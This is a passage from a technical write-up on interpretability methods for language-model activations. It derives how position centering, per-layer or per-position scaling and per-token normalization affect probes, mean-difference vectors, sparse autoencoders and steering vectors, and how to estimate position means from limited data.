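So the best w comes from regressing centered labels on position-centered activations. Centering the labels is optional because the centered activations sum to zero at each position, so ȳ_t has no effect on w. This is a special case of the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, which Ding proves for any set of control variables. The equivalence still holds if training penalizes large weights in w, as long as it does not penalize the position intercepts.

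The position intercepts can matter a lot. Suppose an activation has a single coordinate, equal to 10 for late tokens and 0 for early ones, plus 1 if the concept is present. At q = 0.9, a least-squares probe on raw activations has a weight of 0.077. Its prediction rises by 0.77 from early to late tokens but by only 0.077 when the concept appears, so it mostly detects late tokens. After position centering, the probe's weight is 1.

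Now suppose there is a second coordinate that is 10 for late tokens and 0 for early ones, whether or not the concept is present. The raw probe can then have weights w = (1, −1), which are orthogonal to the position offset (10, 10), so the offset cancels and the probe gives the right answer for every token. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and their position means span only about ten, so a raw probe with enough training data can do the same. Centering should matter more when training data are scarce, when the penalty on weights is strong, or when the concept lies partly along the position directions.

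A raw probe can also use position as a shortcut. At q = 0.9, guessing "concept" for every late token is right 90% of the time, but a probe that learns this will fail on texts where the concept comes early. Position centering blocks the shortcut, so it also lowers accuracy on texts where the shortcut works, even compared with a probe that has position indicators. As Ding explains, centering the activations and adding indicators yield the same w, but their errors match only if the labels are centered too. The probe with indicators predicts ȳ_t + w · (x − μ_t), where ȳ_t is the base rate at position t. The probe on centered activations with one intercept predicts ȳ + w · (x − μ_t), where ȳ is the overall average label. A fall in accuracy after centering therefore does not mean that the probe found a worse direction.

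The theorem also explains why centering shrinks a mean-difference vector but not the weights of a probe. It requires adjusting the regressor for position, while adjusting the response is optional. A probe regresses the label on the activation, so centering the activation by position adjusts the regressor. A mean-difference vector is the least-squares slope of the activation on the 0/1 label, so the same centering adjusts only the response and leaves the label unadjusted.

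The researcher can instead recover Δ in full by subtracting from each label the share of tokens at that position that carry the concept. At q = 0.9, the label of a late token becomes 0.1 if the token carries the concept and −0.9 if it does not. Regressing the activations on these adjusted labels gives a slope of exactly Δ, even if the activations are not centered.

### Why the equivalence is only approximate for logistic probes

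Most probes use logistic rather than least-squares regression, and for these, subtracting position means once is not the same as adding position indicators. Stammann (2017), in *Fast and Feasible Estimation of Generalized Linear Models*, explains that the main coefficients can be estimated separately from the group effects in linear models, but not in logistic and similar models. The usual way to fit a logistic model is to solve a series of weighted least-squares problems, weighting each observation by P(1 − P), where P is its current predicted probability. The theorem applies within each step, but the means to subtract are weighted and change whenever the predictions change.

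Weighted and ordinary means can be far apart. Suppose three tokens at one position have the values 0, 1 and 5 along some axis, and the current probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.99. The weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0099. The ordinary mean is 2, while the weighted mean is 0.59, because the third token, which the probe already classifies confidently, gets very little weight. The two means are close when all predictions are near 0.5. A probe that separates its classes well has very unequal weights, so the approximation is likely to be worst for the most accurate probes.

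The missing base rates cause a second error. Suppose x is 1 or −1 equally often at each of two positions, and the log-odds of the concept are x + 3 at one position and x − 3 at the other. Both position means are zero, so centering changes nothing. A logistic probe with a separate intercept for each position has the correct weight of 1. A probe with a single intercept fits the concept's probability averaged over positions, which is 0.55 at x = 1 and 0.45 at x = −1, so its weight falls to 0.20. A least-squares probe would have the same weight with or without separate intercepts.

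The exact adjustment for a logistic probe keeps the position indicators in the model. This adds one parameter per position and requires enough examples of both classes at each position, which is hard to arrange for long texts.

### Means from another corpus

Researchers may also take position means from a different corpus, for example because their labeled data set is small. Call these means ν_t. Subtracting them leaves an offset of μ_t − ν_t at each position, and the bias of a mean-difference vector becomes

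Σ_t (p₁(t) − p₀(t)) (μ_t − ν_t)

If the spike in the spike example averages 990 in the other corpus instead of 1,000, the remaining bias is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The cosine with the true direction is then 0.97, compared with 0.04 before centering, so even imperfect means can remove most of a large bias. If the sets already have matched positions, there is no bias to remove, and subtracting ν_t does not change the vector.

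Borrowed means avoid the shrinkage if the concept is rare or evenly spread over positions in the other corpus, because ν_t then does not contain the extra share of the concept that causes it. At q = 1, a researcher could then recover Δ if the position offsets are the same in both corpora, but the researcher cannot confirm this using the labeled texts alone.

For least-squares probes, the choice of corpus does not matter if the regression keeps the position indicators. One of Ding's exercises is to prove that subtracting any fixed vector from the regressors in each group then leaves their coefficients and the errors unchanged. The position intercepts shift by w · ν_t. The same substitution works in a logistic probe if training does not penalize the intercepts.

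### What information about position remains

After centering within a data set, the average activation is zero at every position. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear predictor of the class does better than a constant guess, for any convex loss (such as squared error or logistic loss), if and only if all classes have the same average activation. With positions as the classes, centering meets this condition exactly, so a linear probe for position must fail on the centered data, and its failure reveals nothing about the model.

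Activations can still depend on position after their averages have been made equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover an attribute after its class averages have been made equal. In the worked example with texts A and B, the centered activations at position 2 are twice as long as those at position 1, so length alone identifies the position.

Some measures can detect a difference between two classes in a linear score even when the class averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives the example of AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. If one class has the scores 0, 0, 0 and 4 and the other always scores 1, both average 1. But the first class scores higher only a quarter of the time, so AUROC is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance.

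LEACE itself would instead remove position by applying one affine map to all tokens, without requiring their positions as input. But like the projections described earlier, it also deletes content along the directions it removes.

### Why an SAE has to encode position

Like a probe's single intercept, the offset b in an SAE's reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ z_j d_j cannot vary with position. Suppose the reconstructions are right on average at each position. Then for every t,

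b + Σ_j E[z_j | t] d_j = μ_t

where E[z_j | t] is the average coefficient of direction j at position t. Subtracting the equation for another position s removes b:

Σ_j (E[z_j | t] − E[z_j | s]) d_j = μ_t − μ_s

If the position means differ, the average coefficients must differ too, so the coefficients, called latents, have to encode position. Many content latents could each vary a little with position, but a dedicated position latent is often more efficient for an SAE that may use only a few latents per token.

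Suppose the position means lie on a line from μ − 5u to μ + 5u, where u is a unit vector. Latents in most SAEs cannot be negative, so with b = μ the SAE needs two latents, with directions u and −u, to cover the two halves of the line. It could instead set b = μ − 5u and cover the whole line with one latent. Either way, position uses up one of the k active latents on almost every token. If the means lie on a curve through several dimensions, position can use up more.

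*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports opposite pairs of this kind among latents active on more than 10% of tokens, and some of these latents track position. The derivation shows that the position means alone can produce such latents, although other signals can too.

An SAE will not always learn a position latent. Representing an offset of length 3 removes up to 9 from a token's squared error. If the weakest of the k content latents removes only 4, replacing it with a position latent lowers the error. If the offset has length 1, representing it removes at most 1, so keeping the content latent gives a lower error. We therefore expect more position latents in the middle layers of GPT-2, where the position part is large, than in Llama 2.

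Position also affects when content latents switch on. A latent's input before the activation function is e_j · x + c_j, where e_j is its vector of encoder weights and c_j is a constant. This equals e_j · (x − μ_t) + (c_j + e_j · μ_t), so the threshold for the content signal, e_j · (x − μ_t), changes with position. Suppose a latent switches on when its content signal exceeds 2 on average, but the position offset subtracts 0.5 early in the text and adds 0.5 late. The threshold is then 2.5 early and 1.5 late. A researcher who looks at the tokens that activate this latent might conclude that it represents something about endings.

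Position centering solves both problems by training the SAE on x − μ_t and adding the mean back afterwards:

x̂ = μ_t + b + Σ_j z_j(x − μ_t) d_j

Subtracting the position mean μ_t before encoding and adding it back after decoding is equivalent to using an SAE with separate encoder and decoder offsets for each position. Adding μ_t back is essential when testing the dictionary by putting reconstructions into the running model. Otherwise, later layers receive activations without their usual mean, and the resulting damage would look like a failure of the dictionary.

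The shrinkage also affects SAEs. If 90% of late tokens carry a concept, centering with means from the same texts puts them at 0.1Δ and the other 10% at −0.9Δ. An SAE that favors rare, large signals is then likely to learn a direction for the concept's absence instead of its presence. Centering also removes from the training data any words that a fixed chat template puts at the same position in every text.

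### Position within sentences and paragraphs

Subtracting μ_t removes only the average effect of distance from the start of the sequence, but activations also encode position within a sentence or paragraph. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues projected Gemma 2 2B activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto the direction of each frequently active latent. They then computed the rank correlation between these projections and the distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last period, and classed a latent as positional if the absolute correlation exceeded 0.4. Latents that correspond to position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text occurred throughout the model.

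Position centering cannot remove signals for where a token falls in its sentence or paragraph. At position 200, one text may be starting a sentence while another is finishing one, and μ_200 averages over both. Latents like the one in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that fires at the beginnings of sentences should therefore remain after centering, except near the start of texts, where sentence position and absolute position are correlated.

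One could also center by distance from the last period, subtracting the average over all tokens at each distance. But this distance depends on the text's content, so it is harder to argue that the averages are free of content. Newlines also don't always mark paragraph breaks. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that latents for paragraph position did not respond to newlines added only for formatting.

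### Why the model may need what centering removes

The model may use the offset at each position, even though the offset is a nuisance for many analyses. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that position is always relevant to predicting the next token, since predicting a period requires information about how far into the sentence the model is. On this view, position latents correctly describe the model's state, and position centering moves part of that description from the dictionary into a table of means. This suits a researcher who wants to study content, but an explanation of how the model produces its output is incomplete if it uses only the dictionary and omits the table.

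Attention shows exactly what is lost. A head compares the activations of two tokens, x and x′, through a score of the form xᵀAx′, where A is a matrix of learned weights. Song and Zhong apply their decomposition to this score, leaving out the global mean for simplicity. With pos for the position part and r for the rest, the score has four terms:

xᵀAx′ = posᵀA pos′ + posᵀA r′ + rᵀA pos′ + rᵀA r′

Position centering deletes the first three terms and keeps only the last. How much this matters depends on the head. In the GPT-2 examples that Song and Zhong examined, the first term mainly accounted for attention to neighboring tokens, and the last term for attention to identical tokens. The last term also dominated in induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that came next in its earlier occurrence. Centered activations should be enough to study these heads.

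Song and Zhong found a similar split in the learned weights of many heads, where A is roughly the sum of a diagonal matrix and a matrix that acts on only about 20 directions, the ones along which the position means vary most. If the rest of the activation is orthogonal to those directions and the diagonal entries are all equal, the two middle terms vanish. The head then adds a position score to a separate content score, and centering removes the position score without changing the content score. Both conditions hold only approximately.

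ojorgensen guesses that activations are not centered on zero because an offset also helps the model represent how strong a feature is. Without an offset, scaling to length 1 would turn both (0, 0.5) and (0, 5) into (0, 1), and the next block could not distinguish a weak feature from a strong one. With an offset of (10, 0), the activations are (10, 0.5) and (10, 5). Their second coordinates after scaling are 0.05 and 0.45, so the next block can still tell them apart. ojorgensen does not test this idea, but the arithmetic holds for any offset, including one that depends on position. If the offset is longer at some positions than at others, the next block will receive different values for the same feature strength. Centered activations do not show this effect because centering removes the offset.

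## What dividing by a norm or standard deviation does: derivations

Dividing activations by a scale has little effect when all tokens at a layer share that scale. If the scale differs between positions, one probe on the rescaled activations can be equivalent to a different probe on the original activations at each position. Dividing each activation by its own norm also makes every measured feature depend on all the others.

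### One constant per layer

Dividing every activation at a layer by the same number a preserves the angles between activations and the direction of a mean-difference vector. A probe trained without a weight penalty makes the same predictions, because the weights aw give the same score on x/a as w gives on x.

Dividing activations by a constant a affects a probe trained with a penalty on large weights. To produce the same outputs, the probe needs weights a times as large, which makes a squared penalty a² times as large. For a least-squares probe on one centered coordinate, a penalty of λw² multiplies the unpenalized weight by S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared activations. If S = 100 and λ = 1, the probe keeps 99% of its unpenalized weight. Dividing the activations by 10 lowers S to 1, and the probe keeps 50%. Raising λ to 100 on the raw activations would have the same effect.

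The constant affects SAEs in a similar way if they use an L1 penalty instead of TopK to keep most latents at zero. The loss is then

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

where each dictionary direction has length 1. Without that constraint, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. The same paper uses an SAE with a single feature to show that the penalty makes reconstructions too small. With an input of 1 and λ = 1, the loss (1 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 1/2, so the SAE reconstructs half of the input.

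For an input of size s, the best value is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an input of 1 shrinks by 50% to 0.5, while an input of 10 shrinks by only 5% to 9.5. The same λ therefore shrinks activations by a larger fraction at layers where they are shorter. Dividing activations by a and training with λ is equivalent to training on raw activations with aλ.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal research notes from the AI company's interpretability team, deals with this by scaling the whole dataset by one constant so that the average norm becomes √n, where n is the number of coordinates. The same L1 coefficient λ then means the same thing for models of different sizes, and the suggested default is 5. A sample configuration in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation of a software library, also sets the L1 coefficient to 5, next to an option that scales the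 inputs by an expected average. If a researcher copied the 5 without the scaling, the penalty could be far too weak. For example, when n is 4,096, the average norm after scaling is 64, so on unscaled activations with an average norm of 640 the penalty would be ten times too weak.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) keeps the scaling constant a but replaces the L1 penalty with one that levels off for large latents, λ Σ_j tanh(c|z_j|), for directions of length 1. Training on activations divided by a is then equivalent to training on the raw activations with λ replaced by a²λ and c by c/a, so adjusting λ alone no longer compensates for a change of scale.

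A TopK SAE has no penalty to adjust. Gao and colleagues note that the learning rate of its offset b should in theory grow with the norm of the data, but found that a very wide range of values worked about equally well.

### One scale per position

Dividing by the typical norm r_t leaves a probe's direction unchanged at every position but changes the size of its score. If r_t is 5 early in the text and 10 late, a concept that adds 3 along the probe's direction raises the score by 0.6 early and by 0.3 late.

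Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation at each position also changes the probe's direction. As with a scale shared by all positions, the direction in raw units is the weights divided by the scale, but this direction, w/s_t, now differs by position unless the standard deviations keep the same proportions at all positions. If w = (1, 1) and the standard deviations are (1, 1) at an early position and (4, 1) at a late one, the raw directions are (1, 1) and (0.25, 1), which are 31 degrees apart.

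This is a distortion if the concept shifts the raw activation by the same amount throughout the sequence. If it adds (2, 1) at both positions, the standardized score rises by 3 early and by 1.5 late, so a single threshold no longer suits both. But if the concept's effect grows with the spread of the activations, adding (2, 1) early and (8, 1) late, the score rises by 3 at both positions, and standardization corrects a real difference in scale. A researcher with labeled texts can check which case applies by computing the concept difference separately for early and late tokens, then comparing whether it changes less between them before or after division.

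Spike tokens can also distort the standard deviations. Suppose a coordinate normally has a standard deviation of 1, but in 1% of texts a delimiter at position t produces a spike of 1,000. The standard deviation at that position is then about 100, and dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation by a factor of about 100. At a position where no text has such a delimiter, the standard deviation is still 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. The probe's raw direction would therefore differ between the two positions because of a few tokens unrelated to the concept.

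### Converting a steering vector to raw units

A steering vector computed from standardized activations has to be converted before a researcher can add it to the running model. Let Δ be the intended shift in standardized units. The new activation x′ must satisfy

(x′ − μ_t)/s_t = (x − μ_t)/s_t + Δ

The position mean cancels, which leaves

x′ = x + s_t ∘ Δ

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With the standard deviations above and Δ = (1, 1), the researcher adds (1, 1) at the early position and (4, 1) at the late one. Adding (1, 1) at the late position would produce only a quarter of the intended shift along the first coordinate.

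Probe weights are divided by the standard deviations instead. At the late position, w = (1, 1) becomes (0.25, 1), which is 62 degrees away from (4, 1). Per unit of raw length, adding (0.25, 1) raises the probe's score by 1.03, the largest increase any direction gives, while adding (4, 1) raises it by 0.49. The divided weights move the activation mainly along the second coordinate, which varies less. The multiplied shift reproduces a difference measured between two sets of texts, so multiplication is the right conversion for a mean-difference vector.

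That conversion still assumes that the concept's effect is constant in standardized units. Suppose instead that the raw difference is (4, 1) at both positions. Standardizing gives (4, 1) early and (1, 1) late, which average to (2.5, 1). Converting this average back gives (2.5, 1) early and (10, 1) late, so the first coordinate is too small early and far too large late. A mean-difference vector computed from raw activations, with matched positions, avoids this error and needs no conversion.

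The same issue affects steering with SAE latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends recording how the inputs were centered and normalized, the lengths of the dictionary directions, and how a steering strength translates into activation space, because a coefficient of 1 may not produce the same intervention in two dictionaries. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates and a typical activation length of 50. In an SAE trained on activations rescaled to length 1, raising a latent by 1 shifts the raw activation by 50. With Anthropic's scaling to an average length of 64, the shift is 0.78.

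### One norm per token

After per-token normalization, the projection onto a concept direction u of length 1 is

u · x / ‖x‖

which is the cosine of the angle between u and x. It measures how much of the activation lies along u relative to everything else. Suppose the concept is the first coordinate. The activation (3, 4) has length 5 and a normalized projection of 0.6. If the second coordinate grows to 9.54, the length doubles to 10 and the projection falls to 0.3, although the concept component is still 3. A concept can therefore seem to fade along a text only because activations get longer.

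The same arithmetic creates dependencies between unrelated features. The squared coordinates of a normalized activation sum to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink. When two features both have the value 1, each has a normalized value of 0.71. If the second rises to 3 while the first stays at 1, the first's normalized value drops to 0.32. A researcher looking only at normalized activations might conclude that the second feature suppresses the first.

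Normalization also removes any information held in length alone. Aparin and Gaintseva's classifiers performed near chance when given only length, which suggests that little is lost for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, but their result doesn't cover other properties. Running an analysis with and without normalization can help reveal such a loss. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) computes the correlation between PC1 and activation norm, then repeats its principal component analysis on activations of length 1. If a pattern disappears in the second analysis, it probably depended on length.

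### The argument from RMSNorm

The main argument for per-token normalization is that the model does nearly the same thing before each block. Gao and colleagues usually train SAEs on activations taken directly after this step, because that is the form in which the model uses them. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) writes the full operation as

RMSNorm(x) = r(x) · γ ∘ x

where r(x) is a positive number, √d/‖x‖, and γ is the learned gain for each coordinate. The next block begins with linear maps, each of which computes scores of the form

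q · RMSNorm(x) = √d (q ∘ γ) · x / ‖x‖

Doubling the norm while the concept component stays the same halves the concept's contribution to this score. On this view, the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 correctly describes the change in the signal that reaches the next block, which the unchanged raw value of 3 does not show.

The argument is convincing for questions about the next block's input, but less so for questions about what the residual stream contains, because blocks add their updates to the raw activation, not to the normalized one. Suppose later blocks leave the concept component at 3 but add other content until the activation has length 30. The normalized projection then falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The earlier 0.6 is not enough to predict this drop, whereas the raw component stays at 3 throughout.

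The learned gain is another difference. With γ = (2, 1), the normalized activation (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8), and its angle to the first axis falls from 53 degrees to 34. Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between activations before and after normalization and found a substantial rotation at each layer. Llama models use RMSNorm, and dividing by a norm does not turn a vector, so their rotation must come from the gain. Sun and colleagues leave the gain out of their formula because the weights of the next linear map can absorb it. Absorbing the gain leaves the model's output unchanged but changes the angles between normalized activations, so a researcher who compares angles should report whether they include the gain.

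Models with LayerNorm also subtract the mean over a token's coordinates. Gupta and colleagues found that activations have almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1) on average, even in models trained with RMSNorm, so leaving out this subtraction should usually change little. *Algebraic Dead Directions* proves that the subtraction creates a direction along which LayerNorm's output never varies. Scaling each principal component to equal variance then requires excluding that direction or setting a minimum divisor, to avoid dividing by zero.

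### Why the order of centering and normalizing matters

The model normalizes the raw activation, including its offset and any spike. If a researcher centers the activation before normalizing it, the result is no longer close to the input of any block.

Centering activations before normalizing them can lead to the opposite conclusion from normalizing them first. For example, the activations (10, 0) and (2, 0) differ only in length, and their mean is (6, 0). Centering first gives (4, 0) and (−4, 0), which normalize to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in length becomes the largest possible difference in direction. Normalizing first removes the difference by making both activations (1, 0), and centering then gives (0, 0) for both.

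Centering activations before normalizing them can also destroy information about a feature's strength. In ojorgensen's account, weak and strong features remain distinguishable after normalization because of a shared offset, which centering removes. Without that offset, a weak feature or any small random deviation from the mean looks as strong as a strong feature after normalization.

Normalizing activations after centering them by position can bring back a position offset. Suppose the centered activations of three texts at one position are 2, −1 and −1 along one axis and zero along all others. Their average is zero, but after normalization they become 1, −1 and −1, which average −0.33. At another position, the activations might be distributed symmetrically, so their average would stay zero. A linear probe could then detect position again, even though centering had made the position means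 equal. Normalizing first and then subtracting the position means of the normalized activations avoids this, but the results no longer have length 1.

The SAEs of Gao and colleagues normalize first, and subtract the learned offset b afterwards, inside the SAE. With scales shared by all tokens at a position, the order makes no difference, provided that the researcher computes the mean in the same units as the activations it is subtracted from:

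(x − μ_t)/s_t = x/s_t − μ_t/s_t

### How scaling changes what an SAE learns

Squared error gives more weight to activations with larger norms. If an SAE's reconstruction error is the same fraction of every activation's norm, a token with 10 times the norm of another contributes 100 times as much to the loss. Gao and colleagues found that first-token activations in GPT-2 small have more than 10 times the norm of others, except at the earliest layers and the last. The first token's share of the loss also depends on the length of the training sequences. At a ratio of exactly 10, it accounts for 100/163, or 61%, of the loss in a sequence of 64 tokens, and 9% in a sequence of 1,024.

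Training on normalized activations removes this weighting. If y is the SAE's reconstruction of x/‖x‖, then

‖x/‖x‖ − y‖² = ‖x − ‖x‖y‖² / ‖x‖²

so each token's raw squared error counts in inverse proportion to its squared length. This can change which directions the SAE learns. Suppose a sequence has one spike token of length 50 and 63 other tokens of length 5, and the SAE has room for one more direction. It can represent the spike, or a content feature that adds 1 to half of the 64 tokens. On raw activations, the spike direction removes 2,500 from the squared error and the content direction removes 32. On normalized activations, the spike direction removes 1, while the content direction removes 32 × (1/5)² = 1.28. The better choice is now the content direction.

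Gao and colleagues believe that one of the main effects of normalization is to give first tokens less weight. This may be harmful. When they replaced activations with reconstructions at layers where first tokens have large norms, predictions worsened more at the first position than elsewhere, even though the relative reconstruction error was lower there. Small relative errors in an activation with a large norm can evidently affect the model's predictions.

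Dividing by a typical norm per position weights each position by 1/r_t², but longer activations still count more within a position. Dividing by s_t weights all coordinates equally, so a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as much as one with a standard deviation of 10, even if most of its variation is noise. Delisle and Tan found a related trade-off, in which scaling principal components to similar variances lowered the content error but raised the total error.

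With an L1 penalty, a latent whose direction is perpendicular to the other active ones switches on only when the component along that direction exceeds λ/2. Under per-token normalization, this threshold is λ‖x‖/2 in raw units. If λ = 0.8, the threshold is 2 for an activation of length 5 and 4 for one of length 10, so the concept component of 3 in the earlier example would activate its latent in the first case but not in the second. Without normalization, the raw threshold is the same for all tokens, so longer activations tend to have more active latents. The penalty therefore falls more heavily on long activations with normalization and on short ones without it, and a trend in length along the sequence will produce a trend in sparsity.

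Scores computed in different units are not comparable. For one GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan found that the content FVU was 10.9 times the total FVU on raw activations but nearly equal to it on normalized ones.

### What to store

The table lists what a researcher needs to convert a shift Δ back to raw units. The counts are for a layer with 4,096 coordinates and texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Divisor | Shift in raw units | Numbers to store |
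|---|---|---|
| One constant a per layer | aΔ | 1 |
| One typical norm r_t per position | r_t Δ | 1,024 |
| One standard deviation per coordinate and position | s_t ∘ Δ | 4,194,304 |
| Each token's own norm | ‖x‖Δ | 1 per token |

Restoring whole activations after position centering requires another 4,194,304 numbers for the position means. Gao and colleagues' version requires two numbers per token, the norm and the mean over coordinates. That would be ten million for a training set of five million tokens, such as the one Delisle and Tan use.

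A researcher who tests an SAE inside the running model does not have to store the norms, because the original activation x is available. Multiplying the reconstruction by ‖x‖ restores its scale. But later layers then get the correct norm from the original activation rather than from the dictionary, so the test cannot show whether the dictionary captures information held in the norm.

Adding ‖x‖Δ when steering usually changes the activation's norm, so there is a further choice of whether to restore it. With x = (3, 4) and Δ = (0.6, 0), the new activation is (6, 4), and its length rises from 5 to 7.2. Scaling it back to length 5 gives (4.16, 2.77), which has the same direction and therefore almost the same effect on the next block's input. However, the shorter vector will turn further when later blocks add their updates.

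## Estimating position means from data

Researchers have to estimate the position mean μ_t from a limited number of texts, though the formulas so far treat it as known. The estimate's random error is usually largest late in the sequence, because few texts are that long. The estimate also depends on which texts they use and how their code counts positions.

### Sampling error

Let n_t be the number of texts that reach position t, and Σ_t the covariance matrix of the activations there. If the texts are independent, averaging divides the variance of each coordinate by n_t. Adding up the coordinates gives the expected squared error of the estimated mean μ̂_t:

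E‖μ̂_t − μ_t‖² = tr(Σ_t) / n_t

The trace tr(Σ_t), the sum of the coordinates' variances, equals r_t², the square of the typical centered norm. If the typical centered norm is 50 and there are 1,000 texts, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is 2,500/1,000 = 2.5. The error then has a length of about 1.6, and halving it takes four times as many texts.

Subtracting μ̂_t shifts every activation at position t by the error in μ̂_t. Global centering leaves the offset pos_t in place, so position centering helps only if the error is shorter than pos_t. If pos_t has length 5, the error is equally long when μ̂_t is estimated from 100 texts. With 50 texts, the error has length about 7, and position centering makes the positions differ more than before.

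The formula underestimates the error when several sequences come from the same document, because their activations are similar. If each document supplies four sequences with a correlation of 1/3 between them, 1,000 sequences give only as much precision as 500 independent ones. Spikes also increase the error. If 1% of texts have a spike of norm 1,000 at position t, the error with 1,000 texts rises from 1.6 to 3.5, so it helps to remove spike tokens before averaging, wherever they occur.

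In Song and Zhong's decomposition, the estimated mean at position t is μ + pos_t plus two error terms, the averages of ctx_c and resid(c, t) over the sampled texts. If the same texts cover all positions, the average of ctx_c is the same at every position, so it shifts all activations equally and cannot create a difference between positions.

When activations are centered with means estimated from the same texts, they are shorter on average than centered activations from new texts. Each activation is part of the mean subtracted from it, which reduces its expected squared length to (1 − 1/n_t) r_t². For a new text, the expected squared length is (1 + 1/n_t) r_t². With five texts at a position, activations from new texts therefore have 1.5 times the expected squared length of those used to estimate the mean. If only one text reaches the position, its centered activation is zero.

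### Smoothing across neighboring positions

Position means change gradually and vary in only about ten directions, so neighboring positions can help improve each estimate. The simplest method is to replace the estimated mean at position t with the average of the estimates from t − h to t + h. If the errors at different positions were independent, a window of 21 positions would cut the error from 1.6 to 0.35. The gain is smaller in practice because the activations of neighboring tokens in a text are correlated.

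A steady drift cancels out within the window, but a curve does not. If the drift itself changes by a vector of length κ at each step, the window adds a bias of length

κ h(h + 1) / 6

With κ = 0.01, the bias is 0.18 for a window of 21 positions and 4.3 for a window of 101. The wider window is therefore much worse, even though its random error is smaller.

Because the position means have low rank, projecting the estimated means onto the directions along which they vary most also reduces the error. If the noise were equally strong in all 4,096 dimensions of a layer, keeping ten directions would cut the error by a factor of 20. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and the projection removes less noise if those high-variance directions overlap with the position directions, as the larger cosines in Llama 2 suggest they do.

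A researcher can also fit each coordinate of the means with a few low-frequency cosine waves. Song and Zhong prove that this works when the similarities between position vectors change smoothly along the sequence. The ten lowest frequencies capture over 99% of the squared similarities in GPT-2, but only about half in their small models trained on addition. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, ten waves per coordinate require 40,960 numbers, compared with 4.2 million for 1,024 separate means.

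We can use held-out texts to choose how much to smooth the estimated means. At position t, the expected squared distance between a new activation and a candidate mean m_t is tr(Σ_t) + ‖m_t − μ_t‖², where μ_t and Σ_t are the true mean and covariance of the activations. The first term is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the smallest average squared distance to the held-out activations should be closest to the true mean.

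Position 0 has to stay out of the smoothing. If its mean has a spike of 1,000, a window of 21 positions adds 48 to the estimated mean at position 10, and centering then subtracts that amount from tokens that never had a spike. At position 0, a window cut off at the start of the text gives an estimate of 91, so centering leaves most of the spike in place. The spike would also dominate the directions found for the projection, and a fit built from slow waves cannot reproduce such a sudden jump.

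The next few positions also need care. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, found that after the first layer the first four tokens have clearly distinct means, while the means at later positions are still nearly alike. When they interpolated between position means, they left those four unchanged. In the earlier example of a head that attends equally to all tokens, the offset at position t shrinks as 1/(t + 1). Averaging over positions 1 to 11 overstates the offset at position 6 by a third, while an equally wide window around position 100 introduces almost no error. The window should therefore be narrow at the start of the text and can widen later.

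### Why late means describe long documents

Only long documents reach late positions. *Short Data, Long Context* (Huber, Chang et al., 2026) lists the word counts of documents in a language-model training set. The table shows how many of 1,000 such documents would run past a given word, and what the sampling error of the position mean would be with a typical norm of 50.

| Word in the document | Documents remaining | Length of the error |
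|---|---|---|
| 154 | 900 | 1.7 |
| 466 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 935 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 1,441 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 4,955 | 10 | 15.8 |

The drop is steeper when the texts are single entries from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. In one check, Delisle and Tan obtained 10,111 Gemma tokens from 128 entries with a limit of 128 tokens per entry, and 13,810 with a limit of 512. On average, 79 texts reached each of the first 128 positions, and about 10 reached each of the next 384.

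More data reduces the random error in position means but does not make the documents that reach late positions typical of the corpus. Suppose 90% of a corpus consists of news items with 300 tokens and 10% of reports with 2,000 tokens, and the activations of reports differ from those of news items by a vector D. The position mean then contains 0.1D up to token 300 and all of D after it. Centering leaves 0.9D in the first 300 tokens of a report and removes D entirely from the rest. A probe for reports would appear to lose the signal after token 300, although the uncentered activations still contain it.

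One remedy is to compute the means from texts of equal length, as Dong and colleagues did. Song and Zhong likewise used sequences of a fixed length. In the example, means from reports alone contain D at every position, so centering subtracts D from every activation and does not distort comparisons between positions. However, these means also include any position effects specific to reports.

Another option is to cut documents at random points and run each piece through the model as a separate text. Every position then receives a similar mix of content, but most pieces begin in the middle of a passage, so the model processes them without the earlier text it would normally have.

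A third method keeps all the texts and fits ctx_c and pos_t together by least squares. This compares each report with itself, so the jump at token 300 disappears. The method assumes that a document's type has the same effect throughout the text, which *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives some reason to doubt. In its experiments, the task and the current token together accounted for most of the variance in activations at late positions. If the effect of type grows later in the text, pos_t will include part of that growth wherever only one type remains.

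### Which position index to use

Code usually stores activations in an array with one row per text, but a token's column number may differ from the number of tokens before it. For example, some tokenizers pad shorter texts on the left. Column 0 then holds padding for all but the longest texts, and column 100 might hold the first word of one text and the hundredth of another.

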